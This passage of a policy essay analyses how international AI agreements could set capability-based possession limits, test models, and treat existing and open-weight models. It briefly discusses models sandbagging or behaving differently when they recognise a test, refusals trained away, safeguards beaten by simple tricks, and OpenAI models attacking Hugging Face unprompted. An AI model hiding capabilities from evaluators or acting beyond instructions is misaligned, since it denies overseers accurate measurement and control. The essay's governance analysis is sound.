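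Better tools have the same effect. Before its main test, METR tries several programs for connecting a model to its tools and picks one that suits the model, so a program written next year could raise the score of a model finished today. Scores can also change because of how they are calculated. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its published horizons. Epoch's index fits all its models and benchmarks together, so new results for other models can change a model's score.

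Drafters could freeze R's original score or retest R whenever they retest other models. If the score is frozen, more existing models will cross the limit as tools improve, which makes sense if the aim is to keep a fixed level of danger out of circulation. If R is retested, it also gains from the new tools, so fewer models cross, but the level of danger that the agreement permits rises over time. Even with retesting, a model's status could change, because AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. A newer model that ties with R on a small budget could beat it on a large one.

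In either case, a state could go from complying with the agreement to breaching it without doing anything. The fair solution is to treat a new finding as a rule change that applies from a later date. Drug control works this way. When governments add a substance to the schedules of the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, parties have 180 days before the decision takes full effect, even though the substance itself has not changed. A model's holder would probably need much less time than that to stop using the model and delete it, and a longer delay would leave more time to copy it.

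Inspectors could reduce the number of later surprises by raising the token budget in the first test until the score stops rising, then recording that score as the model's capability. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in roughly this way. If the score is still rising at the largest budget inspectors can afford, it is only a lower bound, and the parties should expect the model to do better later. Retesting every six months, and after any large advance in tools, would catch much of the capability that the first test missed.

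### Who gains from an uncertain result

Treaties have had to allow for measurement error before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but bomb designers could not predict yields exactly. According to a document in the State Department's published records, American officials planned to confirm with their Soviet counterparts that this might cause "slight unintended breaches". The two governments accepted that one or two slight breaches a year would not count as violations. Measuring the other side's explosions was harder, and critics complained that a 150-kiloton test would occasionally register as 300, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*.

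Errors in testing models can be larger than that. The top of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the central estimate. A margin wide enough to protect every innocent holder from such an error would also permit models several times more capable than the limit.

The agreement therefore has to specify how to treat a model when tests can't establish whether it is above or below the limit. If the limit were a time horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.5, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty, could be on either side of it, and so could Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Parties could hold both models if a breach requires the bottom of the interval to be above the limit, but neither if it requires only the top to be above it.

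These rules also give holders different incentives. Under the lenient rule, an inconclusive result helps the holder, who will want fewer tasks, fewer runs and tighter limits on what inspectors may do. Under the strict rule, the holder of a weak model wants as much testing as possible, because a narrower interval would clear it. The strict rule is better for that reason, if inspectors have enough staff for the extra tests. Otherwise a party could lose the use of a harmless model while it waits for testing.

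### What testers need from the holder

METR can test public models through the same kind of connection that customers use, but this is not enough for a possession limit, which should cover what someone who has the weights could get from the model. A company's service often refuses to help with an attack, but a holder of the weights can train the refusals away.

Inspectors need to be able to train a copy of the model before they test it, and the agreement has to specify how much training they may do. One possible limit is 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires no report below that level, so a holder could do that much training without anyone noticing. A model that crosses the capability limit after 10^22 FLOP of further training is therefore in effect over it already. The same draft lets its technical body exempt safety evaluations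 from the training limits, so inspectors could train the model further if they suspected that doing so would reveal greater capability.

Extra training also helps against deception. A model's holder wants it to score low, and might train it to fail at the tested skills. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could use training to bring out abilities that a developer had deliberately hidden. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently than it does in ordinary use, without its holder intending this. In either case the score understates what the model can do, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Inspectors can compare the score with other signs, such as the model's training compute, its pretraining loss and the work its holder gives it, and investigate further when the model scores much lower than these suggest it should.

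Keeping test tasks secret makes it harder for a holder to train a model to score higher or lower on them. METR keeps many of its tasks private, and when it tests open models it uses only hosting companies that agree to retain no data. An international inspectorate would find it harder to keep its tasks secret. The safest place to test a rival's model is on the rival's premises, because moving the weights elsewhere would create another copy that could be stolen. But the holder owns the machines there and could record every task as it arrives.

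The two sides could manage this with a large sealed pool of tasks. Each would write half, an inspector would draw a random sample on the day, and nobody would use the sample again. A holder might contribute impossible tasks to lower the score, but R would fail them too, so the comparison would hardly change. The pool would be expensive because good tasks take skilled people a long time to write.

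Some precedents exist for testing on the other side's territory. The Arms Control Association lists three methods for verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty: seismic monitoring, on-site inspection and hydrodynamic measurement, in which instruments near the explosion track its shock wave. Hydrodynamic measurement required inspectors at the test site, so both governments had to admit them to some of their most secret sites.

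AI companies have also begun to admit outside testers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the nonprofit a high level of access but kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A company and a friendly evaluator can work on those terms, but two rival governments would find them much harder to accept, because the accused government could dispute a finding while withholding the evidence for it. The governments might instead agree on a fixed procedure whose only output is whether the model exceeds R, and let experts from both sides watch the whole test.

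Testing also takes time. METR runs each task six times, about a thousand runs in all, and then checks for cases in which the model cheated or ran out of tokens. It says this takes at least one or two weeks per model, and that covers only software tasks. A laboratory trial with novices would take far longer.

### Letting compute select and tests decide

Inspectors could not test every model in the world, so compute could still serve as the first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulating general-purpose models, recommends following that filter with closer scrutiny, such as evaluations, and letting the results guide the choice of safeguards. Under a possession limit, parties would declare the training compute of their models, inspectors would test those above a set threshold, and parties would have to give up only the models that failed.

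Suppose, as an invented example, that the parties hold 1,000 models and 40 of them exceed R. A high threshold for training compute catches 30 of the 40, along with 60 weaker models that took a lot of compute to train. It misses 10 that distillation or better algorithms made stronger than their compute suggests. A lower threshold catches 38 of the 40, along with 200 weaker models. Testing that correctly flags 90% of the models above R and wrongly flags 5% of the rest catches 36 of the 40, along with 48 weaker models.

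| Design | Models tested | Correctly banned | Missed | Wrongly banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute line alone | 0 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 36 | 4 | 48 |
| High compute line, then test | 90 | 27 | 13 | 3 |
| Lower compute line, then test | 238 | 34 | 6 | 10 |

Adding a test to the high compute line nearly eliminates false alarms but increases misses, because a model must now both exceed the line and fail the test to be banned. Lowering the compute line catches most of the missed models but requires more testing. At one or two weeks per model, one team would need roughly five to nine years to test 238 models, so the inspectorate would need many teams. Testing all 1,000 would catch only two more dangerous models and wrongly ban 38 more harmless ones.

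The right numbers are unknown, and the result depends heavily on the share of capable models below the compute line, which is probably growing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* (2025) estimated that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. On the index in Kaplan's article, o1 is 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o. A compute line could separate the two models only if it fell in a very narrow gap, while a test could distinguish them easily.

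The combined design needs a safeguard for the models above the compute line that will pass every test because nobody has thought of the right test yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues gave this as their reason for not relying on evaluations. The agreement could ban any model above a second, much higher compute line, whatever its scores. That would bring back some false alarms, but only among the few largest models.

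The other addition covers models below the line. A party should be able to demand a test of any such model it has good reason to suspect, such as a distilled copy of its own best system or an unexplained file found on a seized server. Inspectors could start testing the seized file immediately if it was not encrypted. If the holder still has the model, the demand would be useful only if refusal had a consequence, and the simplest one is to treat a refused test as a failed one.

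## How draft treaties treat models that already exist

Whichever trigger the parties choose, some finished models will already exceed the limit when the agreement takes effect. If the text does not address these models, general treaty law determines what happens to them. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty normally does not bind a party in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty took effect for that party. A training run completed before that date is a past act, so under a training limit the owners can keep using the resulting model. Possessing the model is a continuing situation, however, so a possession limit applies from the first day and the owners have to delete it.

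### A ban from the first day

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft bans "possession" of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but has no article on what happens to models that already exist. The only grace period comes from the ratification rules. The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second state ratifies it, and binds each later state 30 days after that state ratifies. A government could give its companies more time by ratifying late, but once bound, it would be in breach for every copy left on its territory.

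The ban would have covered the best models of 2023 but not the ones just behind them. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, estimated at six FLOP per weight per token, with 540 billion weights and 780 billion tokens. Falcon 180B, which an institute in Abu Dhabi had released for anyone to download, took about 3.8 × 10^24. OpenAI never disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates were around 2 × 10^25, twenty times the 10^24 limit. GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, and the largest Llama 2 model, at 8.4 × 10^23, would have been legal.

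Other articles of the draft fit badly with an immediate ban. Under Article VI, an international agency would research "highly powerful" AI systems. The ban binds states, so the agency could perhaps hold models that its members could not. But a state that handed its models to the agency would be transferring them, and the draft bans transfer in the same sentence as possession.

### Keeping old models and capping their further training

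Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for MIRI lets owners keep their existing models but limits further training. Any later training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training and may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. They estimated that between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed in mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, so Scher and colleagues judged it "not feasible" to stop people from using them, but feasible to stop anyone from modifying them on a large scale.

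The post-training cap is 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train the hypothetical 10^26 FLOP model. Above 10^22 FLOP of post-training, the owner may also use only techniques from an approved list. How much improvement these limits would prevent is unclear. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind o1 took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. For a 10^26 FLOP model, less than a tenth could mean anything from almost a hundred times the cap to an amount below it.

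The definition leaves unclear how the agreement treats training runs that are under way when it takes effect. If a partly trained model already counts as "created", its developer could keep the model as it stood that day and add 10^23 FLOP. If it does not, the run counts as new training and has to stop at 10^24 FLOP in total, which a frontier run would have passed in its first days.

The draft does not provide for testing an old model that its owner leaves unchanged. Article XIII allows evaluations of models that come from declared training or post-training. The commentary mentions that someone might discover a new way of prompting that makes "an old AI" perform much better on a critical test. But the tests are used to revise the agreement's thresholds and its limits on research, and a lower training threshold would not remove the old model from use. The strongest tool for taking it out of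 use is in Article VII, which lets the technical body have chips powered off when it cannot tell whether they are doing prohibited work. This would also shut down every harmless model on the same chips.

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It applies the same two caps to existing models but gives their owners less control over later changes. An executive council of fifteen states, ten of them in elected seats, would approve new thresholds by majority vote. States without frontier models could therefore outvote the owners and lower the post-training cap almost to zero. In the later MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto that change.

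### Higher lines and limits on deployment

*A Narrow Path* avoids most of the problem of existing models by setting its ban at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the public estimates in late 2025 for the largest training runs. Some existing models do exceed its lower threshold, which is for licensing or monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the plan also has a rule on post-training, but they give no figure for it.

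Aguirre's plan has the same 10^27 FLOP ceiling but a different rule for models above it. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example in which the American government first asks companies to stop "any new AI training runs" above the cap, which does not affect finished models. But a separate table of risk tiers prohibits deployment of top-tier models, those above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP/s of running, until an international agreement lifts the cap. The table has no exception for existing models, so their owners could only store them.

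Below the caps, Aguirre's tiers depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a model is, so they also apply to both old and new models. A model that is strong in two of these needs a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the risk of major harm is low enough) and independent audits before deployment. One that is strong in all three also needs a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre would add strict liability for anyone who operates a highly capable, general and autonomous system, with exceptions for systems that stay under a lower compute threshold or can be shown to be safe. This liability would give the owner of a risky old model a reason to retire it even without an order.

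The pause that Al Ramiah and colleagues designed applies to training above a threshold initially set at 10^25 FLOP. One of its tools, "model locking", resembles custody. The chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and an outside body keeps the key until it approves the model's release. The team cites an estimate that this would take one to five years to develop, and notes that it would not stop a developer from misusing the model in-house. Model locking also could not secure existing models, because an owner could encrypt one copy and hand over the key, but nobody could be sure that it had not kept another copy unencrypted.

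### Texts from 2026

More recent work on training limits has mostly kept the exemption. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which asks how such an agreement should end, assumes that countries would still be free to deploy systems at least as powerful as today's. It recommends a five-year term, after which the parties would adopt conditions for relaxing the limit, extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A short term makes owners less willing to delete old weights, because the weights would give them a head start if they might be free to train again in five years.

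The sharpest break came in a domestic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". It would also oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, from other models. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so its approach could become part of an American negotiating position.

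The destruction rule depends on a system's capabilities and sets no date. It covers a system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company with a frontier model would argue that its model falls short, citing results like Epoch AI's, in which none of six models did the work of Epoch's staff to the standard expected of an employee. The agency might reply that "a broad range of tasks" does not mean every task. The dispute would matter because violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

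### Whether old models are still safe to run

The difficulty of recalling published weights does not justify exempting closed models, which their developers can switch off. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after the Commerce Department sent it a letter in June 2026. For closed models, the exemption in MIRI's draft depends on a judgement that running them is safe enough. Scher and colleagues worded that judgement cautiously, writing that "as of August 2025" existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" for their use to bring superintelligence much closer.

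The judgement was about the models of August 2025, but the exemption would protect every model that exists when the agreement takes effect, including models that nobody had seen when the judgement was made.

The draft controls running models as well as training them, partly because a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Another reason it gives is that a model could automate a large part of AI development, and better algorithms could then make up for the missing chips.

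The events of 2026 are worrying but fall far short of the catastrophe MIRI has in mind. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and AISI tested a model that could usually complete hacking tasks that take an expert about four hours. AI's role in AI research has changed much more. In September Amodei argued for slowing down partly because AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors. In October METR assessed the size of that effect at Anthropic. Kaplan has since attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, a kind of progress that a research model could supply and a compute cap cannot stop. It would be hard to claim today that running the strongest models does not obviously help AI research.

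The research ban in MIRI's draft agreement applies whether a person or a model does the research, but MIRI planned to verify it by monitoring people. MIRI estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the necessary skills, and proposed to interview them, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers. A model that can do research weakens each of these checks. One engineer with sixteen unmonitored chips and an old frontier model could do work that used to need a team, with no colleagues to report the project.

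The premise nonetheless persisted in 2026. MIRI's May summary still based the limits on training FLOP. In July, Scher and colleagues published a version of the agreement in conference proceedings that still describes it as technically sufficient "if implemented today". In August, Barnett wrote that a regime of this kind would allow existing systems to run because they are "not catastrophically dangerous", and that if this changed, checks on what chips run would have to cover even small clusters.

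That last requirement is the hardest to meet. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall from sixteen H100s to eight, and they expect clusters of fewer than a hundred to be difficult to find. But the hypothetical model takes up 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte per weight, so it would still fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. The limit would have to be six chips to keep the model off unmonitored hardware.

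An easier fix would be to exempt models by name instead of by date. Before the agreement took effect, inspectors would test the candidates, and only those that did no better than the reference model would go on the exempt list. A model that was harmless in August 2025 would probably pass, but one that could do a research team's work would not. The parties would then need a rule for the models that failed.

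### What the choice does to the parties

A party to a treaty could keep its existing models freely, keep them without improving them, place them under joint guard, give them up in stages or delete them at once. The choice affects what developers do before the deadline and the size of the gap between states that have these models and states that don't.

| Treatment of over-threshold models | Reason to train more before the deadline | Gap between holders and others |
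|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Strong | Remains |
| Freeze | Strong, and extends to post-training | Remains, but holders stop improving old models |
| Joint custody | Weaker if others gain access | Narrows if others gain access |
| Reduction by schedule | Weak | Narrows from the top |
| Deletion | None | Closes, if nobody hides a copy |

An exemption for every model finished by the deadline favours the companies that finish the most models before it. Suppose a year passes between signature and entry into force. At the training speed assumed earlier, a company with 100,000 H100s could spend about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in that year, thirteen times what the invented model took. The company might not need to have the chips installed when the governments sign, because Finke cites a frontier data centre that was built in about four months. The stages that lead up to MIRI's agreement would give still more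 warning, because they begin with joint declarations and notices of large runs, and the ban on training comes only near the end.

Naval negotiators faced the same problem in November 1921, when the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference with a list of warships for the main powers to scrap. The list included Japan's battleship *Mutsu*, which he counted as unfinished. Japan had commissioned the ship less than three weeks earlier and refused to give it up. Under the compromise, Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

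The NPT avoided such a rush by setting its cutoff in the past. It opened for signature in July 1968 and recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could have joined only as a state without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could likewise exempt only models finished before the talks began. Developers would gain nothing by hurrying, though some would have to give up models they had trained in good faith after the cutoff. The parties would also need a list of the models that existed at the cutoff, because a weight file does not show when it was made.

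Setting the exemption's cutoff date in the past does not close the gap between the leading country and the follower. In July 2026 Finke put the American lead over China at about seven months. Under a training limit with an exemption, the follower cannot use larger runs to catch up. If the leader's best model took 10^26 FLOP and the limit is now 10^24, the follower has to wait for algorithms to become a hundred times more efficient. At the rates of progress given earlier, that would take between 2.6 and 4.2 years. MIRI's draft also restricts the research that produces such gains, so the lead could last as long as the agreement, which its drafters say might be decades. Salib and Goldstein's warning that China will not accept a permanent second place applies fully here.

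The rest of the world would be further behind. Under the NPT, which has about 190 members, states have lived with two classes for a long time, but they resent it. In return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, the members without them received help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the others would negotiate towards disarmament. India stayed out and called the treaty discriminatory. Impatience for disarmament led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 95 states have signed, according to Finke, none of them with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement has more to offer states without frontier models, because a holder can let other countries use a model without giving them the weights. Models that anyone can download also blur the line between the classes.

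A freeze on old models also limits how much they can be improved. The Washington Naval Treaty let the powers add protection against aircraft and submarines to the battleships they kept, but no ship could gain more than 3,000 tons. MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training is a similar allowance. With a cap of zero, an owner who learned that a model gives dangerous help with weapons couldn't train that behaviour out. But the same number of FLOP can make a model safer or more dangerous, and these uses are harder to tell apart than a ship's armour and guns. A freeze also gives developers another reason to rush, since they would want to finish post-training as well as pretraining before the cutoff date.

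Joint custody would let the parties keep using a model that neither trusts the other to hold alone. The owner would move its working copies to a site that both sides guard, and the model would run only there. If other parties could use it too, the owner's advantage would shrink, the owner would have less reason to build a larger model before signing, and its rivals would have less reason to build their own.

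The oldest proposal of this kind failed because the two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed through its delegate Bernard Baruch that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, with the controls worked out separately. A state behind in AI would likewise object to opening its data centres before the leader deposited its weights. It would also suspect that the leader had kept a copy, which was less of a worry with bombs because they required scarce plutonium or uranium.

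START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, spread its reductions over seven years. The United States and the Soviet Union each began with more than 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and had to reduce them to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. Each side could check the other's progress before taking its own next step, and neither lost much relative to the other along the way.

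A schedule for giving up AI models would have to go by training compute rather than number of copies, because a party that deleted nine copies out of ten could replace them within hours. Parties might give up all models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP after one year, those above 10^25 after three and those above 10^24 after five. The country with the largest models would then start losing them two years before a country whose best model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would probably want something in exchange in the first year, such as inspections of the other country's chips. Under Finke's five-year term, the last step would fall on the day the agreement might lapse.

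START I required the two sides to eliminate missile silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, which satellites could see, but not to destroy the warheads they removed. An equivalent measure for AI would cut the number of chips that may run over-threshold models without requiring states to delete the model files. This limit on running models would reduce what a state could do with its old models at large scale, but someone could still run a single copy on sixteen chips.

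The strongest precedent for deleting models on a treaty's first day is the Washington Naval Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite it and START I as treaties that set limits below what states already had. Both treaties made their parties give up what was over the limit, whereas MIRI's draft lets them keep it. The naval treaty named each ship to be scrapped, and the owners had six months to make the ships unfit for war and eighteen to finish scrapping them. A list of 50 to 100 models would be about as long, though it would also have to cover every version fine-tuned from them.

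The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them by a deadline, which members have since set at ten years. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the rule has never been used. The deletion rule in Miotti and Wasil's draft could also go unused. The draft needs only two ratifications to take effect, and both could come from states that have no models above 10^24 FLOP to delete.

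If the holders did join, the rush to train would end, because nobody would spend money on a model that they had to delete. But the holders would have a reason to hide a copy of a model they already had. If existing models were exempt, a secret extra copy would be worth almost nothing to its owner. After a general deletion, the same terabyte of data could be the only frontier model left in the world. Other navies could see that a battleship had been scrapped. A government that had honestly deleted its models would have no such evidence about its rivals, and would have nothing to fall back on if one of them had cheated.

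## Openly released weights and how low a limit can be set

A government can order a company to delete a closed model and send inspectors to watch. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government can't send that order to everyone who has a copy, because no one has a full list of the people who downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open release as irreversible for this reason. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that anyone with a copy can alter it, compress it and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

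States punish people for possessing some digital files, such as images of child abuse, and those laws are worth having even though many copies survive. Partial enforcement of a ban on possessing a publicly released model would achieve much less. Law-abiding companies would delete their copies, while the criminals and hostile governments the ban was meant to stop would keep theirs, and anyone can turn one surviving copy into thousands. Fuller enforcement would require police to search private computers in every country for a file that encryption can disguise as random data.

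Few governments would accept the consequences of banning models that anyone can already download, so a possession limit has to be set above the strongest open-weight model unless the agreement exempts models that are already public. If the parties use the clause based on a reference model R, then R must be at least as strong as the best publicly available model.

Exempting openly released models allows a lower limit, but a company might then have to delete a private model while its competitors downloaded an equally strong public one. The company could also avoid deleting its model by publishing it, which would be worse than letting it keep the only copy. The exemption should therefore cover only models that were public before a fixed date.

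Scher and colleagues accept this floor in their draft for MIRI. They leave people free to use released models because preventing it would not be feasible, and they write that controls on running models would require "more invasive measures".

### How far public models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

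The gap between open and closed models, measured in days, grows by one every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Among the earlier releases that Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Open models kept pace over that period even though closed models improved a great deal.

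The gap depends on the index. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 at launch on a different Artificial Analysis index. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. If the parties had used that index in October with Kimi as the reference model, their limit would have covered only one of those four closed models.

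The gap also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

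In biology, open models may be almost as capable as the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, in which the company's open model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed one. A limit on hacking ability could therefore remove some closed models from circulation, but a limit on that kind of biological knowledge would have restricted almost nothing that was not already openly available.

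### When public models would pass a fixed limit

Suppose an agreement bans possession of any model that scores above 368 on Raschka's index, the level of Claude Fable 5.2. If open models continue to trail closed ones by a fixed number of days, they will reach the limit that many days after Fable 5.2 did. The table counts from December 3, 2026. Its last row assumes a separate limit on cyber skill, set at the level of the best closed model on that day.

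| Gap held constant | Date public models reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | February 5, 2027 |
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3) | March 6, 2027 |
| 177 days (Ergo, if Chinese developers stopped publishing) | May 29, 2027 |
| Six to seven months (Epoch AI, cybersecurity) | June 3 to July 3, 2027 |

The first three dates are slightly late. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on November 11 that Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's general index, so public models would reach 368 at least three weeks sooner.

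Treaties take longer to come into force than the 93 days by which the best public models trail the closed frontier. MIRI expected its own draft to take one to two years. On that timeline, the best public models would have been above a limit fixed at today's closed frontier for about nine to 21 months by the time the agreement came into force.

The parties could instead set the limit high enough that openly released models would not reach it for a year. If those models trail closed ones by 93 days, closed models would not reach the limit for about nine months, so at first it would ban no model now on the market. It might still cover some private models, since Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores privately before they release anything.

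The calculation assumes that developers carry on as they do now. If every country with a leading developer joined the agreement, nobody there could lawfully build or publish a model above 368. A public model would then exceed the limit only if someone outside the agreement released it, or if a developer released it before the agreement took effect.

### Banning new releases above the line

Developers publish weights openly and are usually known, so governments can police releases far more easily than downloads. If the parties banned the release of models stronger than today's best open model, they could agree on a possession limit later without having to raise it to allow for models published in the meantime.

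An agreement can set a lower capability limit for publishing a model's weights than for possessing them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because outsiders can fine-tune it. But a release limit below the capability of models that are already public would achieve little, since anyone denied the new model could use an old one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes the related argument that two equally capable models can warrant different release rules if people have different substitutes for them.

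Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how much time restraint can gain. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Zhipu's open model had similarly strong abilities and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic's restraint could not delay Zhipu's release, but a ban covering both companies could have, until somebody outside the agreement caught up.

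Several proposals would restrict only releases of the most capable models. *MAIAM* would restrict its top tier of models and leave the lower tiers open, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, governments have acknowledged that restricting frontier releases is among the strongest safeguards available, but they have no clear mechanism for doing it.

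### The case for open release

Open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, repeat experiments and check a developer's claims. They also protect users against losing access, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's servers. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, customers abroad could do nothing about it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open models as a hedge against this risk. States without frontier developers would have good reason to oppose a release ban unless it came with guaranteed access to closed models.

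Supporters of open release also make a security argument. After word spread that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies issued a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closing access would move the problem to places that governments can see less well. It compares model weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy, rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and it recommends governing hardware instead.

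In autumn 2026, a wave of critical software vulnerabilities that some called Black October tested the claim that open models do limited harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes in defence of open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he concluded, with some unease, that he had been mostly right. He still expected existing trouble to accelerate without a collapse, but conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how people maintain software. One autumn is weak evidence for either side, because attackers also had closed models and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

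American politicians have a different objection, to the models' origin. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

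The chairmen concluded that such models were already widespread in the American economy, that much of their use was hard to track, and that companies chose them for their price, adaptability and near-frontier performance. They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They expected models to be harder to trace, because a company can rename one and build it into other products. If the United States would struggle to remove these models from its own companies, an international inspectorate would have little chance of removing them from companies worldwide.

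Some of the chairmen's findings are favorable to a release ban. They wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, so China might accept limits on publishing weights for reasons of its own. They also concluded that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an agreement that held back closed models would slow open ones too. But the chairmen also want the United States to build competitive open models, and every strong American release would raise the lowest workable limit just as a Chinese one does.

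### Limits on running and further training

A limit on large-scale running would cover only the services and large operations that use downloaded files, not the files themselves. It would treat stolen and public models alike. It would not stop much of the misuse that people fear from open weights, because that misuse can be cheap. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 each. That would rent sixteen H100 chips for about a day, at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour.

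Some public models are now too large to fit on sixteen H100s. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion weights and would take up 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each. A limit on running models would therefore have some effect on the largest public ones, but probably not for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

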